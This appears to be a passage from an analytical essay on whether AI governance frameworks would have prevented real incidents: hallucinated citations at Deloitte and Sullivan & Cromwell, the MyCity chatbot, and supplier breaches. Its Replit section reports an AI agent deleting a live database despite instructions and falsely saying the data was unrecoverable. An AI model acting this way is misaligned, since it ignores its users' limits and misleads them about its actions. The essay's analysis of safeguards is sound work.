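Deloitte said in a letter released by Australia's Department of Finance (2025) that, at the end of the project, staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool that runs on OpenAI's models, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte had taken more care with a more ambitious use of AI. Before using a language model to analyse the system's code, it had given the client a written proposal that covered the risks, and the client had approved the tool after its own assessment. That approval did not cover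 the routine formatting job that caused the errors.

Everyone on the Deloitte team had received training in responsible use, including the importance of checking AI output against the sources. According to the letter, staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Staff may have missed the invented books because their method of checking citations was poor, or because they skipped some checks despite a sound policy. The second explanation seems more likely, since a search of a library catalogue would have exposed the invented books.

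The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) also wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI. The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded this amount, about 22% of the contract's original value. Deloitte corrected the citations and the court summary after a review led by its chief risk officer, but said its findings and recommendations still stood.

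The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had a similar failure in April 2026. It apologised to a federal bankruptcy judge in New York for an emergency motion that contained invented citations and other errors. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had found the mistakes.

Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) describes the firm's precautions. The firm required lawyers to complete two training modules on AI, tracked completion, and instructed them in its manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". It admitted that staff had not followed its AI policy, and it also missed the errors in a separate review of legal citations. The firm listed about 40 corrections to the motion and related documents. The errors included wrong volume numbers and quotations that did not appear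 in the cases, and some were partly or wholly due to human error.

NIST's Generative AI Profile suggests verifying the sources that a model cites. Both firms already required this, so adopting the framework would have helped only if it had also made the check harder to skip. A law firm could refuse to file a document until it passes a software check that looks up each cited case in a legal database and compares each quotation with the original. This would catch invented cases, wrong volume numbers and false quotations. A person would still have to judge whether a real case supports the argument.

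A firm's incentive to build such a barrier depends partly on whom the courts blame. In an Alabama bankruptcy case, a judge reprimanded a lawyer from Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani over invented cases but did not sanction the firm. According to the ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*, the firm had already voluntarily paid more than $55,000 in attorney fees. A large firm would notice that cost but could easily absorb it.

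### A chatbot for legal questions

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to give business owners reliable information about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup found that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. For example, it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips.

The city kept the chatbot online. The City (2024) reports that officials added a more prominent warning to the page, telling users to double-check the answers and not to treat them as legal advice. But business owners were using the chatbot to find out what the law required, so the warning told them not to rely on it for its main purpose. Trials of general warnings also give little reason to expect that this one changed users' behaviour.

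The city later improved some answers and appeared to restrict the questions the chatbot would accept, according to The Markup (2026). By 4 February 2026, almost two years after the first reports of illegal advice, the city had taken the chatbot down.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) describes inconsistent responses from the MyCity chatbot. When auditors asked the same question about business waste twice, the chatbot first refused to answer, then gave a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. The technology office told the auditors that generative AI would not always be consistent.

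The office also claimed an accuracy rate above 95%. The Comptroller found that the office had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of prompts recorded in its reports instead of the number of questions people had asked. When all the questions were counted, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. Users asked about 2,200 questions in July and August, so if those rates applied to both months, between about 160 and 330 questions did not get an accurate answer.

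The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. The Comptroller reported that 71% was negative, while the office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of responses. Both figures are consistent with the same 50 complaints:

50 ÷ 70 people who left a rating ≈ 71%

50 ÷ 2,200 questions ≈ 2.3%

Neither percentage measures how often the chatbot was wrong. The first covers only the few people who left a rating, and dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave one. The second counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied, including business owners who never learned that an answer was false.

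Microsoft's model produced the errors, but New York City chose to use it for open-ended legal questions and kept doing so after the errors became public. The city could have offered a search tool that only displayed official pages, or limited the chatbot to a short list of questions with approved answers. Microsoft could perhaps have supplied a more accurate model, but only the city could decide whether to use one to explain labour law.

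Following the NIST framework would have meant testing the chatbot before launch, deciding whether to go ahead, and having a way to switch it off. The city could claim to have done much of this. It had published an AI Action Plan on responsible use in October 2023, when it announced the chatbot. It said it already carried out red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail. When the Comptroller asked for more structured testing, the technology office sent a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary did not show whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

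Such disputes can arise even when a policy sets a numerical limit. The Comptroller applied a city policy requiring at least 90% of requests to finish within five seconds, and found that the chatbot took 12 to 16 seconds on some questions. The office replied that these were complex transactions with a limit of 50 seconds. The audit mentions no comparable limit for wrong answers.

### An agent with access to live data

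In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. After nine days of work, the agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr says it had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, including eleven times in capital letters. The agent also said that the data could not be recovered, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually.

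The model did not follow instructions, but the deletion was possible only because Replit let the agent change live data while Lemkin was still developing the app. Replit's chief executive wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". Lemkin could have kept real records out of the app until it was finished, or stored a separate backup. SaaStr admits that it never suspected the test version and the live version shared a database. The Stack, a technology news site, criticised Lemkin's "blithe acceptance" of the agent's statement about recovering the data.

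Within 72 hours, Replit announced that it would separate test databases from live ones for all customers. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database. This restriction protects even customers who know nothing about AI compliance frameworks, and unlike the eleven warnings, it does not depend on the model following instructions.

Publishing the app can still delete a column and its data from the live database if the agent has removed that column from the test database. Replit flags such changes and waits for the customer's approval, so the final safeguard is again a person, who may approve the change too quickly.

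Neither AI framework has a specific provision for keeping test and live data apart, but ISO 27001, the older information-security standard, includes a control for this. A firm that followed the NIST framework might have reached the same safeguard by asking what the agent could damage. It might also have written down that a human would supervise the agent, but Lemkin was already supervising it.

### Break-ins at suppliers

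McDonald's restaurants screen job applicants with Olivia, a chatbot supplied by Paradox.ai. In June 2025 two security researchers logged into an old Paradox test account with the password "123456". From there they found a second flaw that exposed applicants' conversations. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that 64 million records were exposed, including names, email addresses and phone numbers. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says that the researchers viewed the details of only five applicants, that nobody else had used the account, and that the company fixed the problem within hours.

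Paradox announced in February 2019 that it had passed audits for ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, an American scheme in which an auditor tests a company's controls over a period of time. ISO 27001 includes controls on passwords and regular reviews of who has access. Yet an account that nobody had used since 2019 was still open six years later, and the company's penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, had missed the flaw. Paradox told Krebs on Security that in 2019 it had not held its contractors to the same security standards as its own staff. The audits may therefore have given customers an accurate picture of security among Paradox's staff but little information about its contractors.

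In this case, a deployer could have followed ISO/IEC 42001 and learned almost nothing about its supplier's security. The standard has a control on managing suppliers, and companies often satisfy such a control by asking for a security certificate, which Paradox could have provided. It would have been more useful to ask for a list of every account with access to applicants' data and the date each was last used. Communications of the ACM quotes a warning that failures often happen when "both parties assume the other will handle it".

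McDonald's could also have reduced the possible damage without finding the flaw. If the 64 million records had built up evenly over four years, a rule requiring Paradox to delete conversations after one year would have left 16 million exposed. An impact assessment might have led to such a rule.

A breach at another supplier, Salesloft, affected many more businesses. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites and often connect to their customer records at Salesforce. The connection relies on a token, a digital key that lets one service use another without a password. Security Boulevard's *UNC6395 Hackers Accessed Systems via a GitHub Account, Salesloft Says* (2025) reports that hackers entered Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing software code, between March and June 2025. They later took customers' tokens from Drift's cloud systems.

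Hackers used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August, according to the Google Threat Intelligence Group. The group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The theft did not involve Drift's language model, so a more accurate model would not have prevented it.

Salesloft was best placed to stop the break-in, but its customers could have limited what an attacker could do with a stolen token. They could have given Drift access to fewer records, disconnected it when they no longer needed it, or accepted the token only from known network addresses. Under NIST's framework, firms should monitor the risks of third-party products. A good inventory would list Drift, though a less thorough firm might leave out the token and its permissions.

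### Would a framework have prompted the safeguard?

The table gives the answers to the four questions for all seven cases. The fourth column shows whether either AI framework would have called for the specific safeguard before the incident.

| Case | What failed | Who could have stopped it | Would a framework have prompted the safeguard? | What the firm already had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022 | Checking of the chatbot's answers | Air Canada | Probably, through tests before launch | No AI framework existed yet |
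| MyCity, 2023–2026 | Choice of use, and the model | New York City | Tests, yes; an earlier shutdown, perhaps | An AI plan, warnings and some testing |
| Deloitte, 2025 | Human checking | Deloitte | Yes, but the firm already had the rule | AI policies, training and review |
| Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026 | Human checking | Sullivan & Cromwell | Yes, but the firm already had the rule | AI policy, training and citation review |
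| Replit agent, 2025 | The model, and its access to live data | Replit, and partly SaaStr | Not specifically | SaaStr mentions no AI policy |
| McDonald's, 2025 | Ordinary security | Paradox; McDonald's could have limited the damage | Only a general duty to manage suppliers | Paradox passed two security audits in 2019 |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Ordinary security | Salesloft; customers could have limited the damage | Only a general duty to manage suppliers | Varied among customers |

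Deployers could have prevented or reduced the harm in all seven cases, but an AI framework would clearly have helped in at most two of them, Air Canada and MyCity. The two professional firms already had the relevant rule. In the other three cases, the frameworks are so general that a firm following them might not have chosen the right safeguard, and older security standards give more specific guidance.

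Even these judgements may be too generous to the frameworks, because a missing safeguard is easier to recognise after an accident. NIST wants AI systems to be valid, reliable, safe and secure. Almost any failure violates one of those aims, so a reader who knows what went wrong can nearly always find a passage that seems to cover it. The Comptroller, for example, cited NIST's framework when it criticised MyCity's inconsistent answers, but the framework does not specify how often two identical questions must get the same answer. The city could have read the framework's passage on reliability in 2023 and concluded that its chatbot was reliable enough.

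Lemkin could have listed dozens of risks before the deletion, such as faulty code, a large bill, leaked personal data or an app that nobody wanted. Separating the databases looks like the obvious priority only because the agent deleted one.

Researchers could reduce hindsight bias by hiding the outcome from the people who judge the framework. They could describe 20 planned deployments, ten of which later failed, to two groups of experienced managers, only one of which uses a framework. Each manager would name the five most important safeguards for each plan. If the safeguard that later proved to be missing appeared on 60% of the first group's lists for the failed deployments and 55% of the second group's, the framework would have improved the managers' foresight very little. The limit of five matters because a manager who could list a hundred safeguards would include the right one by accident.

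That experiment would test only whether a framework helps managers think of a safeguard. Sullivan & Cromwell had already thought of the right safeguard, but that did not prevent the firm from filing the motion.

### Safeguards that worked

Lists of incidents leave out those that a business's safeguards prevented. Sullivan & Cromwell's review may have caught many invented citations before April 2026, but the firm had no reason to announce them. The one motion in which the review failed is not enough to calculate how well it worked.

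Several incidents happened at firms with AI policies. This does not show that policies are useless, because we do not know how many of the firms that avoided incidents also had one. IBM's survey of breached organisations has the same limitation.

The choice of cases also affects whether deployers or developers seem more responsible. All seven incidents began with a particular business or public body using a tool, so they are likely to include mistakes a deployer could have addressed. A list of incidents that began with faulty models would include more cases like the GPT-4o update, which only the developer could fix.

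The Drift theft is a rare case in which companies that prevented harm can be compared with those that didn't, because one break-in exposed many customers at once, however careful each of them was. The network security company Cloudflare confirmed that the hackers had taken its data. Okta, which sells login software, reported that someone had tried to use a stolen token against it and failed, because Okta accepted the token only from approved network addresses. Both companies specialise in security, so a general commitment to security probably doesn't explain the difference.

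With Salesloft's customer list, researchers could ask every exposed company which safeguards it had on 8 August 2025, whether it followed a framework, and how many records it lost. The answers would show fairly directly whether restricting the token limited the damage. They would show less about the effect of frameworks, because companies that adopt them may differ in other ways from those that don't.
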